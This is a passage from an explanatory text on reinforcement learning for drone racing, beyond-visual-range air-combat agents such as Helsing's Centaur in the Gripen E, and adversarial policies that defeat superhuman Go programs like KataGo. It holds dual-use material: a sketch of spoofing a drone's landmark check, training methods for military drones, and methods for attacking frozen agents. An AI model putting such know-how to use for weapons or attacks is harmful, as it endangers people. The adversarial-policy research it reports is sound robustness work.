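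Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when far ahead as when behind. Human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. They could also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, which Swift had never been trained to do. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make Swift's perception fail.

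### Three ways to deal with a wrong simulator

Suppose a one-kilogram drone dives at 12 metres per second and has to pull out above the floor. In the simulator, its motors produce up to 40 newtons of thrust. Gravity cancels about 10 of these, so the drone can slow down at 30 metres per second squared and needs 12² / (2 × 30) = 2.4 metres to stop. The policy learns to apply full thrust at a height of 2.5 metres. The real motors produce 36 newtons, 10% less, so the real drone slows down at 26 metres per second squared and would need 2.77 metres to stop. It hits the floor at almost 4 metres per second. The policy can observe that the drone is falling too fast, but it can't correct this because it is already using full thrust.

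System identification means measuring the real machine and putting the results into the simulator. If engineers measure the thrust as 36 newtons and retrain the policy, the drone will pull out at about 2.8 metres. The drone loses almost no speed this way, but the method works only while the measurement stays correct. If a draining battery cuts the thrust to 34 newtons, the drone needs 3 metres and crashes again.

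Domain randomisation means changing the simulator's settings between training episodes so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Suppose the developers vary the thrust by 20% either way, from 32 to 48 newtons. A policy that cannot detect the actual thrust must allow for the weakest motors, which need 3.27 metres to pull out of the dive. It will then be safe at 36 newtons, or 34, even if nobody has measured either. But it must also fly more cautiously: if the course leaves only 2.77 metres for the pull-out, it has to dive at 11 metres per second instead of 12, or at 10 if the range is 30%. A range of 5% would be useless here because it does not include the real thrust.

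Swift's developers used a residual model, which keeps the simulator's equations and adds a correction learned from flight data. In the dive, the simulator predicts a deceleration of 30 and the recording shows 26, so the residual is −4. Near hover, the motors need only a quarter of that thrust and the air flows past the propellers differently, so the residual might be zero. Cutting the simulated thrust by 10% everywhere would wrongly apply a correction of −1 near hover. A residual model can fit both cases, so the policy can fly close to the drone's real limits. But the model needs recordings of similar situations. If the recordings contain no dives, the correction for a dive is a guess, and a correction learned on one drone may be wrong for another.

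Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift against other methods in a simulator with more realistic physics, realistic sensor errors or both. Swift finished in every case, but a policy trained with domain randomisation and a conventional controller following the theoretically fastest path could not complete a single lap. Swift had a large advantage, however, because it had trained with the same model that generated the simulated sensor errors. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged this and gave the other methods the error model too. Those methods improved, but only Swift completed the course reliably.

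### What randomisation costs on a real drone

Domain randomisation did much better in later experiments at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the properties of two real drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch, then trained policies with every property varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its measured value. Each policy flew a figure-eight course in three 12-second flights, and the team repeated each flight in the simulator from the same starting point. The table gives the average number of gates that the 5-inch drone passed.

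| Randomisation | Gates in simulator | Gates in real flight | Shortfall | Real average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 10 | 84% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 58 | 46 | 20% | 8.7 |
| 20% | 58 | 48 | 17% | 8.1 |
| 30% | 48 | 42 | 13% | 7.0 |

The policy trained without randomisation was the best in the simulator, so a developer who compared the policies only there would have picked it. In the air it was by far the worst, even though its simulator used measured values, so system identification alone was not enough. A little randomisation fixed most of the problem. More randomisation brought the real results closer to the simulated ones, but partly because it made the simulated flights slower.

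The experiment also exposed a small flaw in the reward. On the 5-inch drone, the 10% policy scored more points in real flight than the 20% policy but passed fewer gates.

Another policy was trained on a range wide enough to include both drones. Policies trained for one drone crashed in nearly every simulated flight of the other, but this policy flew both, passing 46 gates on the larger drone and 31 on the smaller. The best specialised policy passed 39 on the smaller drone. These results come from only three flights per policy on one course, and motion capture supplied the drone's position, so they reflect errors in the simulated physics but not errors in perception.

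### The Abu Dhabi races

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League tested both kinds of error in April 2025. Its organisers supplied the drones, built the course and banned external tracking. Each drone had one forward camera and an inertial unit. A TU Delft team won with MonoRace, beating 13 other AI teams, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*.

MonoRace combined two of the methods above. The team measured the drone's properties from fast flights, then varied most of them by 40 to 50% in training. The policy, trained with PPO, sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Its reward resembled Swift's, but at first nothing in it discouraged large changes in motor commands. An early policy learned to switch between full and minimum power, which overheated the motors, so the team added a penalty for such changes.

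Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks, from cautious to fast, and flew each one 100 times in simulation. The simulator predicted real completion times well, but it was worse at predicting crashes because it didn't include the errors that the vision system made in flight. All the networks finished about 90% of their simulated flights. In real flights, the most cautious network completed 38 of 43, close to the prediction, while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven. This seriously limits the simulator's use for safety assessment, where the crash rate matters most.

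The fastest network also won the knockout against human pilots. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes three former world champions losing to it. The organisers' results list no finishing time for the human in any of the three heats that the TU Delft drones won, and none for either side in the final. Presumably these pilots crashed, and the drone in the final did too. The recorded times show more clearly that the drone was faster. It completed its two laps in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the best human time in the semi-finals and the race for third place was 19.14 seconds.

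The following year, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead and flew cleanly until it crashed. In the last heat the drone clipped a gate and could not recover, a weakness Swift had also shown. *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, a statement from the organisers on Business Wire, reports that TII had the fastest drone in the championship, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for TU Delft. An earlier TII racing drone did not use RL, and it is unclear whether this one did.

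The drones still had difficulty racing alongside one another. In 2025, MonoRace had no way to detect other drones and flew into one during a four-drone race. When four drones started together in 2026, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. TU Delft still went on to win the main multi-drone event. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that disturbances from a nearby drone can disrupt the sensors and cause a loss of control.

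### Unfamiliar courses, changed light and damaged parts

Swift and MonoRace both trained for the course they raced on. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies trained this way can in effect memorise one route. The researchers took a policy that flew a figure-eight course well and added a gate directly on its usual path. The drone did not need to change direction, yet it crashed after flying through the new gate. Another policy turned the wrong way on a new course because its training course had started with a turn in that direction.

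Green and colleagues, who work at the Zurich laboratory that built Swift, trained a new policy on many computer-generated courses at once, replacing each course when the policy stopped improving on it. In simulation, the policy completed 69.8% of courses it had never seen, while single-course policies completed none. It also completed four unfamiliar courses on a real drone, with laps averaging 6.6% slower than in simulation. On those four courses in simulation, it was 14.5% slower than policies trained specially for them. The real flights relied on motion capture, and the gates on every course stayed still.

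Changes in light mainly affect perception. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) found that varying the simulated surroundings more widely made a drone more robust to backgrounds it had not seen. *On Your Own*, by Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), tested TII's earlier drone in a motion-capture arena and then in a hangar where the sunlight changed during the day. This drone used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the physics, so the result concerns perception and has little to do with RL. The drone's average lap was about 1% faster than Kim's in the arena and about 4% slower in the hangar. It had no crashes in the arena and four in the hangar, three of them collisions with Kim's drone. To prepare it for two further venues, the team needed only 80 extra images, new camera settings and a new planned route for each course.

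Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed MonoRace's accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the false readings made the drone misjudge its position and crash. The team then changed the software to use the accelerations predicted by its model of the drone whenever the measured ones differed too much from them. Before this change, the time-trial network crashed in two of four flights, and afterwards it completed all three. Three flights are too few to establish a success rate, but the team also replayed the data from the crashes and found that the new method would have tracked the drone correctly.

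Electrical interference from a badly placed cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in ten other flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted, because the software ignored gate sightings that did not match a gate's expected position. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

A crash could also knock the camera out of line, and the MonoRace team then had to fly a cautious lap and recalculate the camera's angle. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a later TU Delft policy that estimates this angle during flight. It also estimates the motors' top speed as the battery drains, and adjusts its path to match. This avoids some of the caution that randomisation imposes, because the policy doesn't have to fly as if its motors were weak when it estimates that they are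 strong.

### From the racecourse to the battlefield

The training methods should carry over to small military drones, which have the same kinds of motors, cameras and batteries. The races also show that a drone can fly at 100 kilometres per hour without satellite navigation or a radio link to a pilot, so jamming either would not necessarily stop it. However, nobody tried jamming in these races.

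The comparison with military drones is weakest in navigation. MonoRace worked out its position from gates whose size, shape and location were known in advance. Even the policy that flew unfamiliar courses received the exact position of the next two gates. A military drone may have to search for a hidden vehicle in a town so damaged that it no longer matches the drone's map.

Interference in the races was also accidental. MonoRace rejected corrupted images because the gates in them appeared in implausible places. An enemy who understood this check could display a false landmark close to the expected position and move it slowly, so that each sighting looked plausible while the drone drifted off course. Success with random corruption is therefore weak evidence that the check would stop a deliberate attack.

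Racing teams learned from crashes that cost them a few parts. Developers of a cheap attack drone can work the same way, at least on a test range, but developers of a crewed fighter can't. In combat, the harm from a drone crash depends on where the drone comes down and what it carries. The most cautious MonoRace network failed on about one flight in nine. A racing team can accept that rate, but it would be a serious danger in an armed drone flying over its own troops, even if the drone cost almost nothing to replace.

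## Air combat beyond visual range: the Gripen E flights

In air combat beyond visual range (BVR), pilots fire guided missiles at opponents they know only through sensors, often from tens of miles away. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Peter Nilsson, who heads advanced programmes at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, compared it to "supersonic chess". Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, pilots have only partial information about their opponents, and this is the main difficulty of BVR combat.

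The AlphaDogfight agents always had the enemy's exact position and unlimited ammunition, and damage registered immediately. An agent in long-range combat has none of these advantages. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for training such agents. In one test, a missile launched at an F-16 flying straight, 16 nautical miles away, took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on how the missile steered. An agent that decides every 0.4 seconds makes 70 to 90 decisions in that time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 1-point reward for a hit 90 decisions later is worth only 0.01 at launch. A factor of 0.995 raises this to 0.64, but the reward then also reaches dozens of later decisions that may have had nothing to do with the hit.

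Missiles are also scarce. The F-16s in Sun and Tan's speed tests carry six each. If nothing stopped it, an untrained agent that chose at random every 0.4 seconds whether to fire would use up all six in about five seconds and learn little about when to shoot. Sun and Tan's simulator therefore offers a penalty for duplicate launches, which carries the usual risks of shaped rewards.

### Acting on a belief

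A partially observable Markov decision process adds two things to the process that described the patrol drone:

(S, A, Ω, p, O, r, γ)

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s) is the probability of observing o when the true state is s. The agent never sees s itself. The best it can do is keep a belief, b(s), which gives the probability of each state in light of everything observed so far. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

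b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in and predicts where things could have moved. The first factor gives more weight to the states that make the new observation more likely. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an enemy aircraft drops off the radar and is equally likely to have turned north or south. Firing a missile in the right direction earns 10 points on average, firing in the wrong one loses 10, and leaving earns 0. Firing at once is therefore worth 0. But the agent can first point its radar north. The radar detects an aircraft there 80% of the time and shows a false contact 10% of the time when the sky is empty. If nothing appears, then

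P(north) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

and firing south is worth about 6.4 points. If a contact appears, the probability of north is 0.89, and firing north is worth about 7.8. Looking first is worth 7 points on average, although the look itself scores nothing.

A policy that reacted only to the current radar picture couldn't learn this, because the picture is empty before the search and may still be empty afterward, even though the right action has changed from searching to firing south. BVR Gym, another open simulator, gives the agent a table of recent observations instead of a single snapshot.

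An enemy can also make the agent's belief wrong. Pilots can hide from many radars by flying at right angles to the beam. If this cuts the chance of detection from 80% to 30%, an empty screen leaves a 44% chance that the enemy is in the north, and firing south is worth only 1.25 points. An agent trained with the 80% figure would still act as if firing south were worth 6.4 points.

### Centaur in the Gripen E

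In 2025, Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an agent built by the German defence company Helsing. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the work, called Project Beyond. Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot.

Helsing (2025) states that Centaur had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on, though a safety pilot could take over at any time. Centaur did not fire. Both companies say that it told the pilot when to shoot, and the weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The pilot therefore decided whether to fire, but the companies do not say how often the pilot rejected a cue, so it's unclear how much independent judgement this involved. The restriction seems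 to have been a choice for these tests, because Nilsson's slide presentation *AI on wings* (2025) lists engaging targets among the actions Centaur can take.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports instead that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. This contradicts both companies on who was flying. The simulator remark may be a garbled reference to simulated opponents, since Saab mentions a real adversary only for the third flight.

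An airborne early-warning aircraft gave each side extra targeting data, so Centaur did not have to rely on the Gripen's own sensors to find its opponent. In some runs the team switched off the command-and-control data to see how well the agent performed without it. They also varied the starting distance, speed and angle. These are good tests of partial observability, but Saab has not published how Centaur performed with and without the data.

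The companies say much more about the amount of training. Centaur learned by self-play in simulation. Helsing's head of AI, Antoine Bordes, estimated that the agent used in the flights had gained about 50 years of flying experience in a few hours. Nilsson describes a slower routine in which Helsing trained each new agent for three or four days, giving it about 30 years of experience, and delivered one a week. Saab then tested each agent in a Gripen simulator and reported the results to Helsing.

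Nilsson's figure of thirty years in three and a half days is plausible. It requires simulating flight about 3,100 times faster than real time. Sun and Tan's simulator runs a one-against-one fight at 104 times real time in a single process on a desktop computer, so about 30 such processes would be enough. But years of simulated flight are a poor measure of skill. Falco, which won the AlphaDogfight Trials, had 31 years in a much simpler task.

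One of the project's goals was to find out whether an RL agent could beat a human in real BVR combat. Nilsson's slides give the result, under the question "Who won?", as "50/50…in May". They omit the number of engagements, the scoring rule and whether the figure includes simulated fights. If it meant five wins in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate would run from about 19% to 81%. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, said only that it was "not a given" that a human would win. Helsing's claim of "human-level capabilities" may be right, but the companies have not published enough to test it.

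The evidence for fast integration is stronger. Saab aimed to get an agent from simulator to aircraft in under six months, and the dates show that it did. The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-control software, so engineers can change the agent without recertifying the flight controls. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, stressed that the jet was "not a test aircraft", although Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, calls it a testbed. Both descriptions could be fair if a trials aircraft was running the standard software. Separating the software protects the flight controls if the agent's software crashes, but a working agent could still fly the jet into range of an enemy missile.

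### Saab's own agents

On 3 November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. One of them controlled the aircraft in BVR scenarios, according to *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026). Saab trains these agents in what it calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy, where they accumulate millions of simulated flight hours (one million hours is about 114 years).

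The announcement, as carried in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026), states that flight had "validated" the agents' beyond-visual-range capability. It does not give the number of flights, the results, a description of the opponent or who decided when to fire. On these points, Saab has disclosed less about its own agents than about Centaur.

AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab had been testing its agents in the air for about two years. If so, they were aboard a Gripen E before Centaur, although Nilsson had presented Centaur's first flight as a world first for a certified production aircraft. The early trials may have used a development aircraft, or agents that did not fly the aircraft. The trial tasks AIN lists include assessing an area and judging battle damage, which do not require control of the jet.

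Nilsson told reporters that the agents were ready for operational use and that the only obstacle was how quickly the Swedish customer could absorb them. He expected this to take "months, or single digits of years". The academy can combine RL with large language models, but Saab has not disclosed which methods produced the agent that flew.

Saab now has access to a computing centre with 1,152 Nvidia graphics chips. AIN reports that it can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period that previously allowed 1,200 runs. If that period is an hour, each chip would have to simulate about 870,000 hours of flying per hour, more than 8,000 times the speed of Sun and Tan's program. This might be possible with simplified physics and many flights simulated in parallel, but an agent trained that way could learn to rely on the simplifications.

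### One policy in five aircraft

Open research uses simplified aircraft and missiles, but outsiders can examine its numbers. Sun and Tan, one of whom works at China's Air Force Engineering University, tested whether a policy trained in one type of fighter could fight in others. Their policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional controller, tuned for each aircraft, turns those choices into stick and throttle settings, and the simulator picks the target and the missile.

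They trained one policy with PPO using only the F-16 and another using five aircraft. They then froze both and had each fly every aircraft in 960 one-against-one fights against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They repeated the test with the F-16's controller settings in every aircraft. The table gives the percentage of fights won.

| Policy | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
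| Trained on F-16, controllers adapted | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 |
| Trained on F-16, F-16 controller everywhere | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Trained on all five, controllers adapted | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Rule A, a scripted policy | 31.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 44.3 | 8.8 |

On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won an average of 45.5% of its fights with adapted controllers and 13.2% without. Rule A averaged 17.1% on the same four. In an F-22 with the F-16's controller, the policy won no fights. The learned tactics carried over, but only because engineers had tuned a controller for each aircraft.

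The 45.5% depends on the quality of the aircraft as well as on how well the policy transferred. The policy won far more often in the F-22 than in the F-16 it had trained on, and Rule A also did best in the F-22. A fairer comparison is with the policy trained on all five aircraft, which averaged 52.7% on the same four. The difference of about seven percentage points is only a rough estimate of the effect of not training on those four, because varied training also improved results in the F-16 itself, much as domain randomisation helped the racing drones.

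Sun and Tan could recover only the totals from their old experiment, so there is no way to tell how much the results would vary if they retrained the policies. They report only wins, so the split between losses and draws is unknown. Their simulator does not fully model electronic warfare, weather, terrain or countermeasures, and the opponent never changes its tactics.

Other open simulators involve different compromises. BVR Gym uses the same flight model but fires missiles automatically, so its agents only learn to manoeuvre. B-ACE has its own, simpler flight model, and Light Aircraft Game is mainly for close combat. Win rates from different simulators can't be compared, because the missiles, sensors and opponents differ.

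### Who earned the reward?

Fighters normally fight in groups, which creates the problem of working out which aircraft's actions produced the result, known as credit assignment. Suppose a wingman lures two enemies into turning towards it while its leader shoots one of them from the side. If only the shooter earns the 10 points for a kill, the wingman gets nothing for the risk and will learn to stay away. If both earn 10, the wingman also gets 10 points when it wanders off and the leader makes the kill alone.

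A shared reward does contain information about each aircraft's contribution, but it takes many flights to extract. Suppose a flight scores 10 for a kill and 0 otherwise, and the team gets its kill 60% of the time with the wingman's help and 50% without. Helping then adds an average of 1 point per flight. It would take about 200 flights with help and 200 without to distinguish that difference from luck with reasonable confidence. The number grows when several aircraft are changing their behaviour at once.

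Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, chose a shared reward for agents in the Brazilian Air Force's combat simulator. Two F-16s with six missiles each fight two others, starting head-on and 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. For every pair of opponents, the main part of the reward compares how directly each points at the other:

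(angle by which the enemy points away from us − angle by which we point away from the enemy) / 180°

The team's score is the average over all four pairs. Suppose that, in the lure described above, the wingman flees with both enemies directly behind it, so each of its pairs scores −1. The leader is behind the enemies and pointing at them, so each of its pairs scores +1, and the team scores 0. If the agents were scored separately, the wingman would get −1 and would soon abandon its leader. In informal tests, individual rewards produced agents that pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

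Of four algorithms, PPO earned the highest reward, and Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres. These results are encouraging, but they do not measure combat success, because the reward, an angle score plus a smaller speed term, does not count kills. Dantas and colleagues take short episodes with high rewards as a sign of decisive engagements, but an episode ends when either side loses an aircraft, and they do not report how often the agents won. They plan to add the probability of a kill to the reward. The fights take place at constant altitude, and only the engagement part of each agent is learned. Hand-written rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

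Another approach is to give the critic more information than the policy. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Swiss researchers Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues trained a "commander" policy that assigns each aircraft to attack, seek a better position or defend. During training, the critic receives information about the whole battle, including enemies the commander can't observe, so it can estimate better whether a good result came from a good decision or from luck. The critic isn't needed after training, and the commander uses what each aircraft can observe locally.

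The Swiss agents fought with cannon at close range, so their results apply to teamwork and not to combat beyond visual range. In fights of ten against ten, they won 83% and lost 11%. A single network without separate levels won none and lost 94%, even though it could observe everything. But that network also lacked the step-by-step training the others received, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed. The enemy aircraft were also rather weak as a team, because they had no commander and chose at random among the same three kinds of skill, attacking 70% of the time.

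### When the opponent learns too

For an agent learning to fly one aircraft, every other pilot is part of the environment. If those pilots, whether enemies or teammates, change their behaviour as they learn, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) change and the agent faces a different problem. Suppose a missile launched from 30 miles hits 60% of the time because the enemy keeps flying straight. The agent learns to fire at 30 miles. The enemy then learns to turn and run, and the hit rate falls to 10%. What the agent learned about long shots is now misleading, and it must learn to wait until the enemy is closer, which gives the enemy a new behaviour to exploit.

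Freezing the opponents' policies for a while, as the AlphaDogfight teams did, keeps the training problem stable long enough for an agent to learn. The Swiss team trained its agents through four levels: an opponent flying to random points, a harder version of that opponent, self-play, and a mixture of policies from the self-play stage. In one-against-one fights, the F-16 attack policy from the last level won 64% of the time against its predecessor and lost 15%.

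Algorithms that reuse old experience should suffer most when opponents change. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest this is one reason soft actor-critic did worse than PPO in their tests. However, they compared the two at the first level, where the opponent was not learning, so outdated records of its behaviour can hardly be the cause. Soft actor-critic also scored below PPO in the Brazilian work, but the opponents there were scripted too, so the concern is sound in theory but not demonstrated by either result.

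Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have fitted their tactics to predictable enemies, and they plan to use self-play. Human opponents would provide a different kind of variety. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss team connects its agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that armed forces use, so that people can fly with or against them. The team has not yet reported results against human pilots.

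### DARPA's long-range programme

In its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, DARPA plans to test several BVR agents in the VENOM F-16s and then move to formations in increasingly complex situations. The long-term goal is for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

Valpiani leaves open how well combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it. An agent could win most of its fights and still be hard to trust if its failures came without warning. The agent in the radar example would fire south with the same apparent confidence whether the enemy was flying normally or hiding in the north. The lack of warning matters more when one pilot commands several aircraft, because nobody can check each one's radar picture before deciding whether to overrule it.

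Valpiani's successor as manager of AIR, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, described the first VENOM flights as an "early glimpse" of what agents might do. DARPA also wants better predictions from its development process. A useful test would forecast an agent's win rate in simulation, with and without data from other aircraft, and then compare the forecast with real flights. Saab's team flew under both conditions in 2025, so it may already have some of the necessary data.

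## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Researchers have frozen programs that play the board game Go and trained opponents solely to beat them, and the programs lost. No published study appears to have run the same test on an air-combat agent.

Go is far simpler than war, which makes the result more worrying. If high average strength were enough to protect an agent against a determined adversary, it ought to be enough in Go. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so there is no hidden information and no sim-to-real gap. The reward, winning, is exactly what the designers want. The best Go programs learn by self-play, as many air-combat agents do, and they are extremely strong. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but he began each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think,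 while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), observers had thought that even one win would be a success for him.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play to take penalty kicks, wrestle and run past a blocker. They froze the policy of one robot, the "victim", and used PPO to train an opponent against it. They rewarded the opponent only for winning and could not look inside the victim's network. Training the opponent took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victim had needed.

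In the running game, the normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, which only had to keep going, made mistakes and failed to reach the line.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position instead of the real one. With the blocker hidden, the runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore won almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, and training had to find the positions that made this particular runner fail.

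Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, an adversarial policy learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims it did worse than ordinary opponents.

### Best responses and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The function u(π, σ) gives the average payoff to a player with policy π against an opponent with policy σ. A best response to π is an opponent's policy that minimizes this payoff.

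Once the victim's policy is frozen, it is just another part of the attacker's environment. If the victim chooses action b with probability π(b | s), the attacker faces these transition probabilities:

p_attack(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the victim's actions. This is an ordinary RL problem with one learner and no moving targets.

Let v be the value of the game, the best average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee. The exploitability of a policy measures how far below that level a best response can push it:

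exploitability(π) = v − min over σ: u(π, σ)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy from such a pair has zero exploitability, so no opponent can gain by studying it.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose self-play instead produces these three versions of an agent, one after the other:

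| Version | Policy | Average payoff against earlier versions | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always rock | – | 1 |
| 2 | Half rock, half paper | 0.5 against version 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Always paper | 1 against version 1, 0.5 against version 2 | 1 |

Version 3 beats every past version of itself, but it loses every game to a player who always chooses scissors, and it is easier to exploit than version 2. A developer who looked only at the games against past versions would see steady progress.

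A pool of old opponents, like the league APL used before the AlphaDogfight Trials, does not solve this immediately. On average, the three versions play rock half the time and paper half the time. Against that mixture, paper earns 0.5 and scissors earns 0, so training still favours paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only after two more copies of "always paper" have joined the pool. If the agent then switches to scissors and trains only against its latest version, it will switch to rock next and start the cycle again.

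In theory, training against the average of all past play eventually reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors and Go. But it requires finding a best response at every step, which is hard in Go because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can easily try scissors. The equivalent in Go may be a plan of a hundred moves that looks hopeless unless the opponent makes one specific blunder, so two copies of the same agent may never discover it.

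Self-play can work well. *GARIP* (2026) tested several kinds of self-play by freezing each policy and training a fresh opponent against it. In a board game that does not produce cycles, plain self-play gave the policy that was hardest to exploit, and the fresh opponent won only 25% of games. This test sets only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

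*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained the adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game, so the attackers started with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then gradually increased KataGo's search.

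The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A hand-written ban on early passes stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Since the attack could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules, Wang and colleagues repeated it against the patched program.

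The second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then encircles the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, most simply by capturing the small group inside, but it misses them and loses the whole ring.

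This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the program is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. A move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

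Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of running one graphics chip, here an Nvidia V100). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, though a later estimate of KataGo's total lowers the figure to about 10%. A hundred of these chips would take a little over three weeks.

The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this kind of circular result. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move, so a supervisor who relied on this estimate would have seen no sign of trouble.

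Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win none. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose. Shin, by contrast, needed two extra stones in his own favour to win by playing well.

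### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix a weakness that a novice can understand, and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but a version of it that was trained further started winning again.

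For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the convolutional network evaluated groups by a local rule that failed on large rings.

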